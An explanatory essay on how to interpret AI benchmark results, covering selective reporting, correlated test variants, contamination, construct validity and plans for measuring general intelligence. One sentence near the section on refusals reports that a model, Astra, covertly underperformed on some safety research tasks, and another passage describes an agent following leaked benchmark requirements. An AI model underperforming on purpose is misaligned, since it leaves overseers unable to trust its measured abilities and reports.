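Researchers sometimes select failures on purpose. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,145 questions with the same flaw as the original. Each contains numbers that suggest a calculation but describes a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A strong model attempted each draft question. If it spotted the trap too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. The final set included only questions that had exposed a failure.

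Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time. The researchers say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common such failures are. The benchmark works well for comparing models' resistance to this sort of trap, but 54.8% would be far too pessimistic as a forecast for ordinary questions.

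### The best of many attempts

Companies have the opposite incentive, which is to show successes. According to Axios, OpenAI's launch video showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Viewers can't tell from a video how many attempts this took.

The same problem affects much more impressive results. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." For example, on 1 August OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science, at less than $2,000 each. Willison pointed out that the company had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The announcement would have been the same whether Astra had solved ten problems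 out of ten or ten out of a thousand.

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, wanted to supply the missing figure, the number of problems attempted. Bloom, who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

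Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the results two days before Astra's release. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI also ran Astra many more times, often with larger budgets and different harness settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
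| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried at least twice | 0 of 172 | no successes |

Someone could accurately report either that Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his "first serious problem", or that it fails on 97% of open Erdős problems of this quality. Epoch AI treats only the result of two problems solved out of 68 as a score, because each problem got one attempt. The total of five solved problems depends on how long Epoch AI kept trying, since more attempts could raise it but not lower it.

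Even the stricter figure depends on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run as well, but Epoch AI had tracked the cost using another model's prices. At Astra's actual prices, the attempt cost $405, which was over budget, so it didn't count.

Costs are just as easy to misreport. Astra proved problem 548 for $363, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. In the benchmark run alone, the cost per solved problem was around $10,000.

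Many results tables openly include another kind of selection, counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a compiled program does, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts at a 55.9% success rate would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴ of them, or 96%. Sol solved far fewer, so its failures must have been concentrated on tasks it rarely or never solves, where retrying hardly helps, while Astra had few such tasks.

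Extra attempts help most when there is a reliable way to identify a correct one. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof, so a mathematician can ignore every failed attempt. But someone with four drafts of a tax return, only one of them correct, still has to work out which one it is.

### Variants of one trick

Twenty failures on variations of one question are much weaker evidence than twenty failures on unrelated questions. After the car wash post, for example, anyone could enlarge the small sample of failures by changing the distance to 60 metres, or the car wash to a petrol station.

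Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking to driving at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared trips to the car wash with ordinary trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it's close. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similarly shaped curve for both trips. Needing the car at the destination only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models therefore recommended walking to the car wash at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

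Once the curve is known, a failure at 50 metres predicts the failure at 60. Li and colleagues also tested scenarios about filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre, and the curves had similar shapes. With six phrasings of each scenario, there were 18 prompts per model. Six models together got only nine of their 108 prompts right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right because it was less inclined to recommend walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. Both results come mostly from one tendency, how readily a model recommends walking, so a model's 18 answers don't amount to 18 separate findings about common sense.

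Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. Twenty variants with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. The likelihood ratios from the easy question show what is at stake. Multiplying twenty halvings together would cut the odds by a factor of a million, when two would cut them by only four.

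Several successes can also come from a single insight. Seven of the 68 Erdős problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom chose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, but he acknowledges that one new insight might conceivably answer all seven. That would be a great mathematical achievement, but the seven solutions wouldn't be independent evidence of ability.

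### What anecdotes are good for

Anecdotal tests still have some value, because one failure that other people can reproduce is enough to refute a universal claim. Toby Walsh promised to eat his hat in response to one such claim, that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities. If Astra consistently fails at one thing an eight-year-old can do, that claim is false, however many theorems Astra can prove. Someone will probably find such a failure, given how many people are looking. But most definitions of AGI don't require a system to match every human ability, so the failure would not show that Astra falls short of them.

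Replication matters because a single failure can have many ordinary causes, such as a bad setting or a temporary fault. The complaint in Creator Economy is more convincing than most because Astra kept breaking the formatting rules after the reviewer had removed outdated and conflicting instructions. These repeated failures are enough to refute the claim that Astra follows instructions at least as well as Sol in every case. But they come from one person's instructions, so they don't show how many other users would have the same trouble.

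One success can prove that something is possible, but how strongly it does so depends on how likely the success would have been without the ability being tested. A model that guesses has a fifty-fifty chance of correctly picking "drive", and Sonar picked it using a bizarre argument about calories. A proof that passes a line-by-line check is almost impossible to guess, and no solution to any of the 68 problems was known when Bloom chose them. Astra's counterexample to problem 1 therefore shows beyond reasonable doubt that a current system can solve an important open problem by itself, even though half of its attempts at that problem failed.

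Failing a test does not prove that the task is impossible. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI had settled many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs. Less than two months earlier, all of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra had failed on 12 of those 17 problems.

An odd failure is perhaps most useful for suggesting what to test next. Li and colleagues followed the car wash question by testing 14 models on 500 prompts about everyday choices. On 142 prompts in which an unstated fact overruled the obvious choice, the models were right 84% of the time on average. They did much worse, at 61.5%, when the fact was that some object had to be at the destination, as a car has to be at a car wash. The car wash question exposed a real weakness but made it look much broader than it was. The models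 did far better on the other kinds of hidden condition, such as a service that a shop doesn't offer.

In their next test, they wrote 100 pairs of questions that were identical except for a small change that removed the hidden condition. One pair was about moving a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and a lamp, which isn't. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Wunderlich's study, never missed a condition that applied. But in 18% of its answers to the altered questions, it answered as if the condition still applied, while human raters did so about 10% of the time. A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash question every time, and its mistake would appear only when someone asked about an errand that doesn't require the car, such as going there to buy a gift card.

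## Whether a failed test shows a missing ability

Repeating a test can show how often a model fails, but not why. A model that recommends walking to the car wash on every attempt may be unable to work out that the car has to be there, or it may have that ability but not use it under the conditions of the test. The difference matters to anyone who defines AGI by a list of abilities, because a system fails that definition only if it lacks one of them.

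### Performance and ability

Psychologists and linguists distinguish what people can do from what they do on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics under the names competence and performance. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin fails because they don't know the language.

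The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argued that researchers should also distinguish performance from competence in machines. He took his method from studies of infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float, the infants stared at them for longer, as if surprised.

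Better tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but the reason could be the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Signing doesn't require a vocal tract, so his failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language than their failure to speak.

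Firestone applied this reasoning to programs that recognise images. One program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Other failures persisted in fair tests. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial, and neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the difference.

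He asked whether machines process information as people do, which he separates from whether they are intelligent, but his method is still useful here. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a tester should remove obstacles unrelated to that ability and see whether the model still fails.

### What it takes for a model to have an ability

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have tried to define what it means for a model to have a capability. They imagine a man called Kevin who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may judge one vase correctly by luck, or get one wrong because the light is poor. Even a perfect record proves little if he has seen the vases before and remembers their labels.

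Their definition deals with all three problems. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The conditions include the prompt, the settings and the rest of the harness. An output counts as an attempt at addition, for example, if adding the numbers explains the output better than anything else does, so trying doesn't require intentions.

Harding and Sharadin propose a practical test of whether a model's answer is evidence of an ability. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the user had also told the model to answer 57 to every question, its answer would stay the same when the numbers changed, so the correct answer would not be evidence that it could add.

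On this definition, it is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Success under one set of conditions proves that it can do a task, but however often it fails, a better prompt may remain untried. Elicitation is the effort to find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a score can be impossible to interpret if the tester doesn't report the harness and how much elicitation they did. A failure after a month of work by specialists is much stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability than a failure after one careless prompt.

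### Failures with other causes

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which minor changes to a prompt's format shifted a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. A person taking an exam would hardly notice most such changes.

Settings can also cause a failure. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay observes that the models that get the car wash question wrong are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example. It gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research-level physics problems. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 produced no valid answer to one of them because it repeatedly reached the limit on how much text it could output. It solved the same problem in another run, so it plainly knew enough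 physics.

That other run was part of a comparison with and without web search. Astra solved 49 problems with search and 46 without it. Without search, it wrongly declared two of the three additional unsolved problems impossible. However, each agent ran only once in each set-up, and if search made no difference, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score in the harness that preserved its reasoning is stronger evidence that missing software can prevent a model from showing what it can do.

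Sometimes a model fails a test because the question is unclear. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted each convention that the agents had chosen. But unclear wording can't fully explain some of the failures that people blame on it. In one of Phil Nguyen's comedic videos, described by IBM, he told chatbots that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. They replied that nobody could drink from it, when he only had to turn it over. The deliberately odd description might excuse that answer, but ChatGPT still called the cup unusable after seeing a photo of it. When Nguyen turned the cup the right way up on camera, ChatGPT said it must be reversible.

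The answer key can be wrong too. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found mistakes in the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answers were all correct. Checking only the apparent failures can raise a score but never lower it. This is a small concern here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, but some physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an expert and an agent could have made the same mistake.

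Faulty scoring software can also make a model appear to fail. In a study of the car wash question, Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, first used a program that searched each answer for the words "walk" and "drive". It classified every answer that discussed both options as ambiguous, which produced a score of 0% under every condition. Jo noticed the problem and wrote a better scorer.

Finally, a model may be able to do a task but not attempt it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes what a model tries to do, leaving its ability in place. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 57 of the other 60. Its score is 57%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Refusals are easy to see, but a model may also underperform covertly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had done this on some safety research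 tasks.

### Rewording the car wash question

Jo became interested in the car wash question because an interview-coaching program, InterviewMate, had answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk". The program gave its model several layers of instructions, and Jo wanted to know which of them made the difference. Jo tried different combinations on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the question 20 times with each, and reported the results in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

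| Instructions given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Role and a four-step structure | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Role, structure and facts | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The structure is STAR, a technique people use to prepare for job interviews. It required the model to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order, and didn't mention cars. The facts were that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. The structure helped far more than these facts did, even though they were much more specific.

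Jo's explanation is that the structure makes the model write down the goal before choosing an action. A language model generates each word from the text before it, so a goal it has already written influences the recommendation that follows. The answers fit this account. With the role and structure alone, the model had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 correct answers, and as something to do with the person in the three wrong ones.

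Luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 17 and 6 correct answers. But 19 and 20 differ by only one answer, so the experiment doesn't really support Jo's claim that the final layer added five percentage points.

The same technique did much worse in a realistic setting. In Jo's follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when STAR was the main instruction. When Jo put the same four steps inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 runs per profile.

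Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before reasoning. In one informal trial, the answer opened with "Short answer: Walk." The model then went through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. But in the 40 formal runs, Jo's scorer found only seven answers that mentioned the need to bring the car. In most of its failures, the model gave no sign of having reached the right conclusion, even belatedly.

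### Was the ability there all along?

Someone who thinks Sonnet had the ability can point out that STAR gave it no information about cars or car washes, so whatever it needed to know must already have been in the network. After a wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no other instructions, the model then corrected itself 95% of the time, although Jo admits the question is leading.

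In the survey for Wunderlich's study, some people also got the question wrong. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. A tester who assumes that any person would get the question right makes this mistake.

The opposing argument is that an ability isn't general if it depends on a hint from the tester. People who ask a chatbot for practical advice can't give that hint, because they don't know which fact it will overlook. The question tests whether a model can work out which unstated facts matter, and a prompt that makes the model state its goal does part of that task for it. AI researchers have discussed the difficulty of this task, known as the frame problem, since John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. An ability that disappears when a company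 adds instructions about style is also of limited use to that company's customers.

To find out which side is right, a tester could choose one general instruction in advance and try it on hundreds of unrelated questions, including some where the obvious answer is correct. The instruction would be bringing out a general ability if scores rose across the whole set, but it would be closer to a hint if it helped only with errands like the car wash. Jo used a single question and never tried an errand that doesn't need the car. The 100 correct answers could therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to recommend driving, though all 100 mentioned that the car had to be there.

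Another useful experiment would be to let the model supply the missing step itself. Reasoning models can do this without special instructions, but Jo's trials on Sonnet 4.6 ran with reasoning off because one of the settings Jo chose disables it. If the model succeeded with reasoning on and no STAR prompt, the objection about hints would be much weaker. Testers could also give people the STAR prompt. If it raised the human pass rate from 71.5% to nearly 100%, there would be little reason to disqualify a machine for needing it.

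On the present evidence, these models had the relevant knowledge but often failed to use it unless someone structured their reasoning. That is a deficiency in a supposedly general system, which has to identify what matters in situations nobody has prepared it for. The deficiency need not be permanent, though. If one instruction worked across many tasks, a developer could add it to the harness so that users never had to supply it.

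### Passes that mislead

A pass can be as misleading as a failure. The best-known cause is contamination, where test questions or answers were in the model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may copy a benchmark's files when they scrape the web, or pick up its questions from blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions. Removing exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases left in the data can make the questions just as easy to answer.

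*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that an agent stated hidden requirements it had never received in 23% of its attempts at a benchmark, which its predecessor never did. The agent kept following these requirements after auditors changed the task to contradict them. This change, of the kind Harding and Sharadin recommend, showed that the agent was following something it remembered rather than the task it was given.

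The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, including all 15 that had leaked, its score falls to 65%. That is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the 15 anyway. It scores 76% on the 85 questions that hadn't leaked.

This correction depends on identifying the leaked questions, which is difficult. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong answer from the question, so a match suggests memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option much less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks. But the paper also suggests that patterns in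 some of the new questions may have made the hidden option easier to guess, so a match does not prove memorisation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites a review of 55 studies which found that no detection method works consistently across different kinds of contamination, access to models and stages of training.

Keeping the questions private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* warns that it prevents only one kind of contamination. An agent with web access may still find an answer during the test.

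Viral questions are particularly likely to end up in a model's training data. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, thinks that the car wash and cup questions no longer work because they are on Reddit: "It's been learned." She gives no test results, and a model without web search can't learn a question from Reddit until its developer trains it again. But her explanation is plausible for models trained after the questions spread. A new question with the same hidden condition, such as whether to post a bicycle pump or take the bicycle to a repair shop, would be more informative than the original.

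A model can also be right for the wrong reason without having seen the question, as Sonar was when it based its one correct answer on pollution. A test that allows shortcuts can produce many such answers. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion if it used the same words as the premise. "The doctor paid the actor" contains the same words as "the actor paid the doctor", but neither follows from the other. When the researchers wrote examples where the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

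Relying on memory doesn't always undermine a pass. Many of the physics problems required formulas from research papers the agents didn't have, and Astra still solved 46 of 50 without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. But as far as they know, the answers were not public at the time, so Astra had to use the formulas to calculate something new, as physicists do with formulas they have memorised.

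### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

People can misinterpret a model's benchmark score even when the model has never seen the benchmark before and takes no shortcuts. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a dependable score is not enough, because people who look at a mathematics benchmark want to know whether a model can do mathematics in general, including the mathematics needed to file their taxes or price their insurance.

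For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered papers up to 2024 and left out tests that companies published only on their own sites, so newer benchmarks may be better or worse.

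Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of such problems, even though contamination has probably raised scores. They are less comfortable calling it a test of logical reasoning, because a model also has to read the problem correctly and do the arithmetic, and a failure could come from any of these. They recommend testing the components separately to find the cause. They also warn about benchmarks that reuse questions from exams that don't allow calculators. The exam writers chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a pass doesn't predict how a model will handle harder ones.

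Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the same problem in benchmark scores. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models more similarly than a benchmark of reasoning and a benchmark of something else. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings from benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as much as rankings from benchmarks of the same ability. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, affected agreement more than a shared subject did.

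Some of this agreement was expected, because the models ranged from very small to very large, and a large model tends to beat a small one at almost everything. The results therefore don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model, but they do mean that a low score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of a gap in reasoning specifically.

The BBQ benchmark seems to be mislabeled. It is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias benchmark companies report when releasing commercial models. A reader could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias.

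### Checking a reported result

Readers can apply most of these lessons without special equipment, provided the report includes the prompt and the full answer.

| What to check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Read the whole prompt and answer, not just the score | An ambiguous question, a refusal or a scoring error |
| Work out the correct answer independently | A mistake in the answer key |
| Find the model version, reasoning setting, tools and output limit | A failure caused by the set-up |
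| Reword the question without changing its meaning | An answer that depends on the phrasing |
| Change a fact so that the correct answer changes | A memorised answer or a fixed habit |
| Write a new question that needs the same ability | A pass that came from seeing the original |
| Give people the same question under the same conditions | An inflated idea of what people can do |

If a pass or failure holds up under these checks, it is good evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. Few viral examples include enough information to run all of them.

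Astra's one failure in the physics study with web search was on a problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. All the other agents failed it too. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt, and that the person who set the problem had information the agents lacked. They kept it because researchers sometimes have to work from imprecise data and bend a few rules. That may be a useful skill to test, but it is different from physics. Unless Astra also fails a more precise version of the question, the result is weak evidence that it lacks an ability in physics.

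## What a systematic evaluation would need to show

A carefully checked test can show whether a system has one ability. To judge general intelligence, testers need a planned set of such tests and a group of people to compare the system with. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the fullest plan so far, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that earlier proposals, including those by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people.

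### Ten faculties

The plan divides general intelligence into ten faculties and lists specific abilities under each. The table gives one example per faculty.

| Faculty | What it covers | An ability to test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Controlling a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distracting information |
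| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Picking up a task by watching someone do it |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering a planned errand at the right moment |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for some observations |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | Estimating the chance that an answer is right |
| Executive functions | Pursuing goals | Suppressing a habitual response |
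| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Applying everyday knowledge of cause and effect |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to people | Negotiating with someone whose aims conflict |

Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also list ten abilities, but they list reading and mathematics separately and don't do so for attention, metacognition or social cognition. The newer list fits some of the complaints about current models better. Todd thought models were poor at judging how confident to be, which is part of metacognition. When a model recommends walking to the car wash because 50 metres is a short distance, that looks like a failure to suppress a habit.

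Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. They would measure memory by how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately, so a file of notes could count as memory. They also accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Their list is therefore more lenient towards a deaf person than the earlier one, though they don't explain how a missing sense would affect the perception score.

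They hypothesize that these faculties are the ones that matter, and acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how each relates to practical work. A low score for attention would therefore be informative about a system, but an employer couldn't yet use it to predict which jobs the system would get wrong.

### What the tasks should be like

Each task should isolate a particular ability, so that a failure has a clear cause. Together, the tasks should range from easy to hard for people and use several formats, because a system may be unusually good or bad at multiple choice. Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks kept private, to prevent contamination, and an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

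The audit is essential when a test is private, because outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they have never seen. Chandra and colleagues discovered mistakes in their physics answer key only by going back to the people who had written the problems. Keeping the questions secret is also hard, because if the model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. Google DeepMind has been working on this problem, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a trial of cryptographically secure environments for testing proprietary models. In principle, such an environment can run the test without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the tester.

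ARC-AGI-3 meets several of these requirements because ARC Prize kept most of the games private and ran its own tests of Astra. Most of Astra's other launch scores came from OpenAI.

### Which people to compare with

Rebecca Johnson asked which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, but nobody at OpenAI had specified any. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They require this education because many practical abilities develop fully only in adulthood and with formal schooling. These adults should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI.

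ARC Prize's human data come closer to this than most, but still differ from it. ARC Prize did not select its testers for skill at puzzles, but it tested them all in one city. Its baseline also leaves out players who didn't finish a level, which makes it harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. When Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity", he was comparing it with people who had finished the levels.

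The size of the human sample matters as much as who is in it. Burnell and colleagues would express each score as the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. If it outperforms five people out of ten, its true percentile could be anywhere from about the 24th to the 76th. With 385 people, the estimate is accurate to within five points. Scores near the extremes need larger samples. A system that beats 99 people out of 100 could be at the 95th percentile, while one that beats 990 out of 1,000 is probably between the 98.2nd and the 99.5th.

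Few people would agree to take the whole test. At two minutes a task, 385 tasks take almost 13 hours, and ten faculties with that many tasks each would take 128 hours. So the organisers would have to give different tasks to different people and then put everyone on a common scale. Item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues mention, can do this by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together.

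### Three example profiles

The resulting profile shows where the system falls relative to the human sample on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles and do not call any of them AGI.

In their first example, a system scores below the human median on at least one faculty. They write that it has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. Another system scores above the median on all ten faculties, so it matches at least half of the sample on each and should do well in many situations. The last system scores at the 99th percentile on all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample on anything tested. They would still want to examine it further, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

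Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a strict standard, because few people meet it. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only 1 in 11 people, or about 9%, are above the median on all ten. The other 91% are at or below the median on at least one.

Burnell and colleagues write that lagging behind people on even one faculty would clearly show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. That seems too strong when the system falls only slightly short, since most people would also fall slightly short on some faculty. A system at the 45th percentile for attention has an ordinary human weakness, but one at the 1st percentile has a gap that hardly any adult shares. The profile shows this difference, which is a good reason to publish it instead of a count of passes.

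The second profile is also easy to overstate. A system just above the median on everything beats half the people on each faculty, but a different half each time. With the same correlations, it would beat only about 9% of people on all ten faculties.

### Testing the system and not the model

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves in use.

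They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, and compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures, so Hendrycks and colleagues require graders to turn off search when testing memory.

Burnell and colleagues suggest, at a minimum, giving the human participants the same tools as the model. This is fair but sometimes not enough. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a notepad. Giving them an interpreter would have made the conditions nominally identical, but most of them probably couldn't have written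 useful programs in time.

A better solution is to run such tests twice, with and without the tools, and publish both scores. The score without tools isolates the ability, while the score with them shows what a user gets. ARC Prize already does something similar by reporting results from two harnesses. Anyone who cites a result then has to state which system produced it.

### How many tasks are enough

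Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with a measure of its uncertainty, but they don't say how many tasks a faculty needs. Suppose testers want to estimate a pass rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of tasks is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.05²

where p is the true pass rate. The answer is largest when p is 50%, which gives 385 tasks. If the true rate is 90%, 139 are enough. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

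The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a defined pool, that they are unrelated, and that the system attempts each once and either passes or fails. In real benchmarks, the tasks are often related. Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of four variations on one question. If answers within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 544 prompts carry about as much information as 218 unrelated ones.

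Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes how the researchers estimated the uncertainty in the score using a method called the bootstrap. A computer picks 136 prompt families at random from the original 136, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the margin of error. The computer picks whole families because a model tends to pass or fail the prompts in a family together, and treating them as independent would make the margin too small.

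A system must pass 299 unrelated tasks in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%, by the same calculation as for repeated runs of one question. One failure raises the requirement to 473 tasks. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% is within the 1% limit, but it would pass all 299 tasks only about 22% of the time.

These margins don't account for choices the tester makes after seeing the results. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, and it did better at "none" (35.2%) than at "low". Someone who tries six settings and reports the best will get an inflated score however many tasks there are. The tester should choose the setting in advance or use a separate set of tasks to find it.

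### Ten chances to fail by accident

Testing ten faculties creates another problem. Suppose a system truly meets the standard on all ten, but each test has a 5% chance of failing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A system that should pass would therefore appear to lack a required ability in two evaluations out of five. If a shared problem, such as a faulty harness, caused errors in several tests at once, the figure would be lower, but not below 5%.

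One remedy is to lower the error rate of each test to 0.5%, which brings the total down to about 5%. That takes more tasks or a more lenient pass mark. Another is to retest any faculty the system fails, using new questions. The chance of two false failures in a row on the same faculty is 0.25%, so the total falls to about 2.5%. But a retest also gives a system that should fail a second opportunity to pass by luck. If its chance of doing so is 5% on each attempt, its chance over two attempts is almost 10%.

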